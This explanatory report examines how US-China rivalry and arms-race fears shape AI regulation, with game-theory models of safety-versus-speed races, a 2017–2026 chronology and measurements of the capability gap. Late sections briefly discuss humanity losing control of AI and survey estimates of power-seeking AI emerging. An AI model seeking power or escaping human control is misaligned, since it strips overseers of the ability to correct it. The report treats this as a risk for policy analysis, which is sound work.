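# How rivalry between states and fear of an AI arms race shape AI regulation

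## What an AI arms race is and which government choices it may affect

An AI arms race is a contest in which states speed up the development of artificial intelligence because they fear that a rival will gain power over them. The phrase nearly always refers to the United States and China. Scholars disagree about whether such a race is under way, but officials in both countries cite the competition to explain their AI policies. They often use the race argument, which is the claim that a country must avoid or remove rules on AI because the rules would let a rival get ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces this argument through American politics since 2022 and finds a similar, though not identical, pattern in Beijing.

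### Arms races and the security dilemma

Scholars of war use "arms race" more narrowly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more countries raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other rather than to domestic pressures. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely entangled foreign and defense policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 25. The British and German naval buildup before the First World War is a standard example.

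By that measure, Scharre found no AI arms race. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, which is too little to make total military spending grow at anything like Wallace's pace. That figure is now old, but a bigger problem with applying the definition is that most AI spending is not military.

Scharre thinks a broader idea, the security dilemma, fits better. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm. The political scientist John Herz described it in 1950, and *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) sets out its elements: no authority stands above states to protect them, neither side can be sure what the other intends, each competes to protect itself, and everyone ends up less secure.

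The United States, for example, tightened its limits on chip sales in the name of national security. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that China saw the limits as an attempt to contain its AI industry and preserve American hegemony. Chinese commentators summarized by Asia Times (2026) expected that further limits would push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. If they are right, the United States will lose some of its leverage over those firms and have a new reason to worry.

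Nobody in that sequence has to want a conflict, but restraint would not necessarily have been wiser. Scharre draws on the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that making a rival less secure can be useful, for instance as deterrence, and that the harm comes from how the rival responds. Competing is sometimes the rational policy even for a state that expects this response.

### How AI differs from missiles

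AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike a missile, which is a weapon that a government buys and a rival can count. Scharre compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and expects its larger long-run advantages to come from civilian uses because gains in productivity compound. A government that slows AI for safety may therefore give up economic growth as well as military power. Speeding up AI may alarm a rival even when the goal is economic growth.

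Companies build most AI, at least in the United States. Private investment in AI there approached $300 billion in 2025, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026), while direct federal contracts for AI came to a little over $7 billion in 2026. An American government that wants to win an AI race therefore has to act largely through firms, which have their own interests. In China, state-backed bodies pay for much more of the infrastructure.

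AI also "escapes easy counting" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Tests of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments can look at the same systems and reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Each might even believe it would win a war.

AI also spreads quickly. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) describes a "rubber-band" pattern: within months, open models, which anyone can download, repeatedly close most of the gap with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Abiri objects to the race argument on the grounds that a lead that disappears in months does not justify giving up safeguards.

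The strength of the objection depends on how much a lead of a few months matters, which is also what much of the dispute over safety rules is about. If AI soon helps to design its own successors, a short lead could grow into a lasting one, and Rendall and colleagues note that some writers expect the first country to reach that point to dominate the world. They think racing for such dominance would be disastrous, and that China does not yet appear determined to pursue it. In Späth's view, coming first does matter in the contest between the two large powers, but other states can get all the AI they need without building frontier models.

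### The choices at issue

Rivalry could affect five kinds of government decision.

- Safety regulation means binding rules that make developers test, report on, limit or answer for AI systems in order to prevent harm. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments, though they also police political content. In the United States a connected choice is preemption, a federal law or order that overrides or blocks the laws of the states. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but it did not become law.
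- Export controls are legal limits on selling or giving foreigners access to chips, equipment, software or computing power. In June 2026, Al Majalla reports, the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic, even if they lived in the United States.
- Subsidies include public money for data centers and research. The European Commission, for example, announced a €20 billion initiative for very large computing sites.
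- Military rules settle how much testing a system needs before soldiers use it and which decisions people must keep. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
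- International agreements range from joint declarations to treaties. Two governments can adopt the same word for a risk without applying it to the same cases, or without accepting any cost because of it.

Rivalry need not push all government choices about AI in the same direction. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, observed that American talk of a race was now being used to justify direct investment, subsidies and export controls as well as deregulation. A government can loosen its rules on developers at home while tightening its rules on trade, so the question of whether rivalry produces more or less regulation has no clear answer.

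### Six ways rivalry could affect them

1. Rivalry makes rules look costlier. When a competitor keeps working, a month of testing costs a country its relative position as well as money, a trade-off that game theorists have put into formal models. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", and in September 2026 Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews (2026), in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

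2. It prompts measures to slow the rival. Export controls are the main one, and they add rules where the race argument would remove them. They also hurt some firms on the home side, and AI Now found the chipmaker Nvidia deeply unhappy at losing a large market.

3. It moves decisions to security agencies. Once a government classes AI as a security matter, defense and intelligence officials gain a say over it and more of the record becomes secret. Companies may welcome this: in filings from March 2025 that Abiri examines, OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed security partnerships with federal agencies, including access to classified intelligence about threats.

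4. It leads large powers to press smaller ones. At a summit in Paris in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned European governments against "excessive regulation" and against working with authoritarian regimes, and Al Majalla reports that Washington increasingly ties access to American AI to talks on trade and security. China has been recruiting too, with AI partnerships that Asia Times counts at 28 nations.

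5. It gives companies and politicians an argument for what they already want. AI Now found the race argument deployed against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing in 2018 included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

6. It can also prompt more safety testing. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid endangers the country that built it, whoever is ahead. Before the November 2026 meeting Bessent said that the two governments would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

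Several of these can affect the same decision. Fear of a rival can reduce or increase safety testing, so a finding that rivalry "matters" is of little use without the direction of its effect.

### Chronology, 2017–2026

- July 2017: China publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- October 2018: Xi tells the Politburo that China must take the high ground in core AI technologies.
- October 2022: The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.
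- July 2023: China issues its interim measures on generative AI.
- October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI.
- November 2023: Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, as China-US Focus records.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
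- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- May 2025: The House passes the moratorium on state AI laws.
- July 2025: The White House publishes *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.
- May 13–15, 2026: Trump pays a state visit to China, the first by an American president in nine years according to Fudan University (2026).
- September 23–25, 2026: Xi pays a state visit to the United States. The two governments agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced.
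- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year.

### What would show that rivalry caused a choice

Much of the evidence is public statements, and a politician who cites China as the reason for a decision may have wanted to make it anyway. Wallace faced the same problem with navies and missiles, so his definition of an arms race excludes military growth caused by domestic forces. Four checks help determine whether rivalry influenced a decision on AI policy.

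Timing is the easiest test to apply. If rivalry caused a choice, the choice should come after the rival began to look more threatening, and nobody should have been preparing it earlier. By this test, AI Now's history makes it harder to defend strong claims that rivalry caused American deregulation, because technology companies had clear commercial reasons to resist privacy and antitrust laws whether or not China was gaining on them. But timing alone is weak evidence, because there have been so many alarms about AI since 2022 that almost any decision comes soon after one.

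Another source of evidence is the reasons officials gave in the text of a law or order and in the hearings and papers behind it. Trump's order of January 2025 makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". This kind of wording shows that the drafters thought rivalry was a good justification, but it is poor evidence of their motives. Private papers are better evidence, where historians can get them. An insincere argument can still affect the result. If a senator cites China only to please a donor, and three colleagues change their votes because they really fear China, rivalry helped cause the result. There is less evidence for Beijing. Abiri concedes that scholars have to infer its motives from public messages and successive versions of rules, because the deliberations are closed.

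Showing that the race shaped a policy also requires ruling out other explanations. The draft of China's 2023 measures on generative AI would have required a license before any release, and the final version dropped that requirement. Abiri presents this as a sign that the race shapes Chinese regulation. It may be, but a government that wanted economic growth, or that listened to firms' complaints that they could not comply, would have made the same change. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence that fits one and not the others, such as looser rules only where American competitors are strong.

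Scharre describes an older American case, the development of the V-22 Osprey military aircraft. The program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The program manager blamed a funding deadline for the missing tests, though skipping them looks just like the corner-cutting that people fear from an arms race.

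Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by checking the sequence of events, the stated reasons and the rival explanations. Comparing cases allows a further test. If fear of a rival drives deregulation, governments that feel more threatened should loosen their rules more than governments that feel safe, and the same government should loosen them more in anxious years than in calm ones. If rules change in the same way everywhere, a common cause such as lobbying by the same few companies becomes more likely. The two countries with the fiercest rivalry also have the largest AI industries, so comparing them with the European Union or South Korea makes it hard to separate the effects of fear from those of commercial interest. Comparing different years or different uses of AI within one country reduces that problem, though governments and their advisers also change over time.

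## Game-theory models of racing and regulation

Game theorists, unlike historians, study the race argument through invented players with clear aims. They work out what each player would do if it reasoned well and how those choices would affect safety. This can show whether the argument is logically consistent before anyone asks whether a real government followed it.

### Racing to the Precipice

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, an Oxford paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, which would transform the world. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with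 the highest score wins.

The winner then switches on its AI. The project succeeds with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. The teams do not care who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when teams knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a small amount, ε.

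- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. When μ is large, capabilities are widely spread and a small trim rarely changes who comes first.
- Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se. The trim therefore gains the team εse/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The trim therefore costs it ε/n.

If the gain from cutting precautions is larger than the loss, every team cuts them, and if it is smaller, every team adds more. Teams stop adjusting when se/μ = 1/n, which gives the paper's result, s = μ/(en). Safety, s, cannot exceed 1, so teams take full precautions whenever μ/(en) is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

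With the relative importance of capability (μ) and the enmity between teams (e) both set to 1, two teams in the model each choose a safety level (s) of 1/2 and face a 50 percent chance of disaster. Three teams each choose 1/3 and face a 67 percent chance. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, s rises to 1 and the risk disappears.

With e = 1, two teams at full safety each have an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54, so full safety does not last. When both teams are at s = 0.5, they are still equally likely to win, but each team's expected payoff has fallen by half to 0.25. Neither can improve on that alone, because moving to 0.4 or 0.6 would reduce its expected payoff to about 0.24.

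### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
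| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a level of precaution s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a limit of 1. For two teams with e = 1, this is x/2. The strongest possible team, at x = 1, takes the same precautions as it would without knowing its capability, and every weaker team takes fewer. A weak team knows that it is probably behind, so it has little to lose by taking more risk.

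When every capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead, Δ, divided by e, up to a limit of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2. The runner-up could then draw level only by dropping every precaution, and an AI built with no precautions is worth nothing to it. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would have a reason to overtake. The average lead between two teams is one-third, so the risk is 67 percent.

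Friendlier relations eliminate the risk only if no team knows how strong any team is, including itself. Two teams that know their own strength still face a 56 percent chance of disaster at e = 0.5. Governments know at least something about their own AI industries, so the zero is the least realistic figure in the table.

The paper's conclusion that information raises the danger also needs a qualification. Some knowledge is worse than none, but going from private to public knowledge can help or hurt. It lowers the risk at e = 0.5, as the table shows, but raises it from 33 to 42 percent at e = 1 and μ = 2. With private knowledge, a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams happen to be weak, whereas with public knowledge it is enough for the top two to be close. When capabilities are widely spread, a close top two is more common than all the teams being weak.

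More teams usually mean more risk, though not always. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, with each team knowing its own strength, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five, because a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

### A safety rule in the model

The race argument is about rules, which Armstrong and colleagues did not include in their model, but their payoffs are enough to work out what a rule would do. If a rule holds both teams to full safety, both scores fall by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

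The harder case is a rule in only one country. Suppose two countries have μ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, and a law requires full safety in one of them while its rival observes this and responds. The rival does best with a safety level of about 0.82, and it wins two times in three. The race argument is right that the regulated country becomes less likely to win, since its chance falls from one-half to one-third. But its expected payoff rises from 0.25 under racing to 0.33, because the chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 percent. The rival cuts safety less because it no longer needs such deep cuts to stay ahead.

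This result depends on how much speed a country gains by cutting corners. At μ = 0.2, where capability matters little and recklessness matters a lot, the same law reduces the regulated country's expected payoff from 0.05 to less than 0.03. The result also depends on the rival seeing the law and believing that it will last. Still, even in a model designed to show a race to the bottom, a rule can be worth having when it lets the rival get ahead.

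### Luck, and what rivals can see

In the Armstrong model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the one with the higher score is only more likely to win. Its advantage increases with a parameter called decisiveness, m. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 88 percent at m = 20.

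More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then buys a large gain in the chance of winning. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge. In the paper's main example (μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), public knowledge is riskier when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety, and the second effect is larger only if small leads matter a great deal. The paper therefore warns about hype. If officials wrongly believe that AI progress is fast and certain, they will treat the race as more decisive than it is and give up safety for no benefit.

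They illustrate the model with four historical cases.

- In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built at speed. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.
- The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in public in 1957, with the Americans close behind, and a space race followed.
- South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race.
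- Most states that could build nuclear weapons have not tried, since everyone can see how far behind they would start.

Each case fits the model's prediction, but the authors chose the cases and give only one for each combination of knowledge and gap. The missile case is also a poor match. The United States built more missiles, which is different from building them with fewer precautions, and the "large gap" existed only in American estimates.

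Two extensions of the basic model bear on AI policy. If tests by the race's loser can also cause a disaster, both states take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. AI looks more like this case than the basic model, since a laggard's system can do damage before the race is over. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster, and suggest that democracies care more. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

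A government might want to know whether a rival has stopped advancing, as well as how capable it is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the question of stopping with a model of two firms, which they note may also apply to states. Each firm advances until it decides to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's profits, but also the chance per year of a disaster that ends everyone's profits.

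If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point, another step would add less to a firm's profits, in percentage terms, than to the risk, even if its rival stood still. Past that point, a firm will stop if its rival does. Both firms know this, so neither goes any further.

Slow detection can remove this limit. If each firm learns too late that the other has stopped, racing forever becomes self-enforcing and disaster becomes certain. When trust is so low that each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection is not always better, because at middling levels of trust it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

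The two results on information are compatible. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing how strong a rival is makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that knowing what a rival is doing makes it safer. Ideally, a treaty inspector would report whether a training run had stopped without revealing how good the model was. In practice, an inspector who could confirm that the run had stopped would probably also learn something about the model's capabilities.

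Fudenberg and Koh began from remarks at Davos in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused. Firms in the model have the same preference once the risk is high. Hassabis and Amodei also risked nothing by saying this, since neither expected to have to act on it.

### When a rule helps and when it hurts

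In all of these models a disaster hurts everyone. The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors have used a game in which it hurts only the company that took the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the version by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe work moves a company forward 1.5 steps and safe work 1 step. The race has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. At the end, a company that often chose unsafe work may lose everything it has earned.

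A simplified version shows why a safety rule might help or hurt. Suppose cutting corners on safety makes a company faster but carries a probability p of ruin. The faster company takes the whole prize, and two equally fast companies have even chances. Against a safe rival, cutting corners is worth 1 − p and staying safe is worth 1/2, so a company cuts corners if p is below one-half. Suppose also that the public values the technology 50% more if it arrives sooner. The public then gets 1.5 × (1 − p) from two unsafe companies and 1 from two safe ones, so it prefers the unsafe ones if p is below one-third. A safety rule hurts when p is below one-third and helps when p is between one-third and one-half. Above one-half, two safe companies would stay safe without the rule.

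The middle band exists because the companies bear the risk while the public shares the benefit of speed. If the public also bore the risk, as it would with a dangerous frontier model, the range where the rule does harm would shrink.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played such a game, and falling behind led them to develop AI unsafely. This agrees with Armstrong's model, in which weak teams gamble, and with the American missile program. However, the players were individuals, without the ministries, budgets or voters that states have.

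### To race or to pause

In other recent models, states face a simpler choice between speeding up and holding back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". A state that pauses therefore loses security, and safety falls to the lowest workable level.

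That conclusion is built into the formula, which has no term for disaster, so no level of danger could make a state slow down. The rivalry coefficient determines how much a state dislikes its rival's progress, but it doesn't affect the conclusion. A state would want as much capability as possible even if the coefficient were zero.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) does include the danger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries decide simultaneously whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate and neglect the risks. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk, they accelerate. If the risk is larger, they may still accelerate because each fears the other will, but an agreement to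 hold back becomes more stable. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who work at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, concede that the model leaves out much of the real competition.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) went further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, arguing that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. Their model is about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every economically important field. A state that pauses is perfectly safe, while one that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The key quantity is C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely. C has no upper limit, whereas Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than defeat by a bitter enemy.

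Suppose that two evenly matched states would each have a half chance of winning if both paused, and that a state racing alone would win unless there was a catastrophe, which has a 15% chance of happening. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −C, racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C and pausing together is worth 0.5. A state should therefore pause if its rival does, provided a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. Most governments would presumably consider human extinction worse than that.

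Roussel and colleagues found four possible situations, depending on C and on the gap between the states. In the first, both states pause whatever the other does. In the second, both race, and this is most likely when they are level. In the third, which lies between those two, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the laggard, which has less to lose, races to overtake it. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because a state is less sure that it would benefit from racing.

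The result depends heavily on the 15 percent risk estimate. That figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely and who were not comparing a national race with a national pause. In the simple case above, a government that put the risk at 1 percent would pause only once C reached about 49.

Standard investment theory predicts that investors will wait when a technology is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are spending faster. David Tan's *The Suicide Region* explains this as a race to move first, in which fear of the rival outweighs fear of disaster. A Lowy Institute article describes the suicide region as the zone where both governments know the technology is unsafe and still press on. A later version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), lists two important simplifications, that the players are identical and that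 safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. The second means that governments in the model cannot gain safety knowledge faster by spending more on it, which is the first thing a worried government would try.

Economists have also studied competition within an industry. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that dividing the same resources among more firms leads them to spend less on safety and more on speed. In their model, past a certain number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This gives regulators a reason to tolerate mergers. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can also slow deployment, when firms hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes.

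### Competition between regulators

The race models assume that safety slows development. Other theoretical work concerns firms that move to escape the rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a game in three steps in *AI regulation*. First, a government regulates what companies do on its territory. Each company then complies, leaves the market, or moves the regulated activity abroad while still serving the same customers. Finally, the government accepts this or extends its law beyond its borders.

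Google Books is their example of a successful move. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on copyright's fair-use defense, and European readers could still use the service. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 is an example of how the government replies. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress required American companies to produce data wherever they keep it.

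Rivalry enters the game when several governments play at once. A country can attract firms with light rules and leave others to bear the harm, as Ireland did with taxes and regulation inside the European Union. Governments can also write rules that keep foreign products out and favor local firms. Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes: separate national regimes, harmonized rules, one large market imposing its rules on everyone else, or a fragmented internet. They expect fragmentation for AI, with occasional bursts of cooperation, because too much is at stake for any power to accept another's rules.

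Politicians tend to conflate the claim that a rule will drive companies abroad with the claim that it will slow down the companies that stay, but the theory treats them separately. A rule on selling AI services is easy to escape, because a company can supply them from anywhere. Training a frontier model requires an enormous data center, and Lancieri and colleagues note that large physical assets make escape expensive. A testing rule for frontier models should therefore drive away fewer companies than the race argument implies, at least if chips and electricity are scarce in other countries.

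The theory's weakness is that almost any outcome would fit it. Most areas of international law show a mixture of fragmentation and cooperation, and because the theory doesn't specify payoffs or numbers, it can't be used to work out how much rivalry would move a government from one response to another.

### The arguments for and against racing

All the models depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how much winning is worth, how bad a rival's victory would be and how likely a disaster is. The public argument over racing is largely about these quantities.

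The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner made a well-known case for racing in June 2024. As Rendall and colleagues report it, he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and he wanted the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead. He argued that a "healthy lead" would let it slow down at the critical moment to get safety right, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him calling a treaty without such a lead "fanciful". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also backed the idea of racing in 2024, calling for a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

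Rendall and colleagues answer that a race brings three dangers: a rival may overtake the United States, the contest may start a war, and humanity may lose control of AI altogether. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing.

The case for racing depends on the winner gaining a decisive and lasting advantage. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build a leak-proof missile defense, which would cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would be hard to overcome even for a superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead. Nobody can settle this dispute while the technology does not exist. But if the advantage would be decisive, China would have a reason to attack before America acquired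 it, so advocates of racing cannot assume that China would do nothing.

Aschenbrenner's claim about using up a lead to improve safety has some support in theory. In Armstrong's model with public information, a leader that is 0.6 ahead takes three times the precautions of one that is 0.2 ahead, because it values success and knows the size of its lead. A real government might misjudge its lead or keep racing anyway. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would have the right aims. That judgment may be too harsh now that Washington has promised to share testing methods with Beijing, though sharing them is a much smaller concession than giving up a lead.

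In these models, a preference for a democratic winner is expressed as enmity, e. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship sets e close to 1, or above 1 if they would prefer disaster to defeat. Armstrong and colleagues left values above 1 out of their paper. Rendall and colleagues accept that the fear of permanent dictatorship is reasonable, but note that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator at home. And if Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that democracies cut more corners against autocracies, racing would make the democratic side less careful.

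Some of the critics' premises are also weaker than others. The danger of being overtaken is a weak argument against racing unless American racing would provoke a Chinese effort that would not otherwise happen, since a country that does not race can also fall behind. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would. They blame American companies and officials for much of the talk of a race and doubt that China has joined one, but a secret program would leave few public signs. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan rather than the state's, but it weakens the claim that only Americans talk this way.

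Rendall and colleagues themselves give good reasons to doubt that war would break out. Both countries have nuclear weapons, cyberattacks might not stop a program, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The risk would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. War seems to be a remote danger that becomes real late in a race.

Loss of control is the critics' best argument because it does not depend on what China wants. Aschenbrenner accepted the danger but disagreed with the critics about the remedy. The size of the risk is uncertain. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or more, but a review from the same year concluded that it was hard to be very confident either way. Even a small probability would matter greatly if the result were extinction, which is why C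 can exceed 1.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven things an American project to dominate AI would have to do: keep its lead, keep AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, keep control of its systems, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent a seizure of power at home. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of success, all seven would succeed less than half the time. Barnett and Scher consider an international halt less risky. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors one. But a halt would also require many things to go right. States would have to agree to it, inspect one another and maintain it, perhaps for decades, and Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually bring superintelligence within reach of ordinary hardware.

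Sharing effective safety methods makes sense on both views, because no country gains if its rival loses control of an AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

### Governments as players

Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide AGI development and can always speed it up by taking resources away from safety. This assumption is doubtful for the United States, where companies do most of the work and Congress, the president, the courts and fifty states all have some say over the rules. A legislature might also weaken a safety rule as part of a bargain over another issue, and the models omit such bargains. They also assume that each country has a single view of the risk, but American officials disagree about it.

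The models are hard to refute because analysts can choose values for the main quantities that fit whatever governments do. If two governments race, an analyst can conclude that they thought the prize was worth the risk, and if they pause, that they thought it wasn't. Testing the models requires a measure of those beliefs that does not come from the behavior being explained. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest using how confident officials sound about the pace of progress. If their model describes AI policy, governments are likely to relax safety rules as their officials become more confident that a small lead will decide the contest.

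Even if a race model fit the evidence well, it would not show why a state weakened its rules. Suppose one legislature drops a testing rule because it fears China and another drops the same rule to please its AI companies. All of the race models would represent both decisions the same way, as a decrease in s.

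## Measurements of the race: capability gaps, spending and stated aims

David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", said in June 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could cause it to lose the lead, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). Researchers who tested models found Chinese ones a few months behind, but counts of chips show that China has only about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States. The effect of regulation on the lead is much harder to measure.

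### How far behind Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with the best closed models on public sale. For each open-weight model, it measures the time between the first day a closed model had scored as well and the day the open model's weights came out. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

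On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025.

These figures compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing countries. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, and the method leaves out Chinese models with private weights.

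The measured gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work, because developers can tune a model to a public test. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months falls within this range, so the lead he described, unlike the missile gap of the 1950s, roughly matches outside measurements.

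The gap also changes with release dates, so the choice of week can support a claim that China has caught up or that it is falling behind. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, the model scored 55 on a separate index from Artificial Analysis, where only one model did better, with 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

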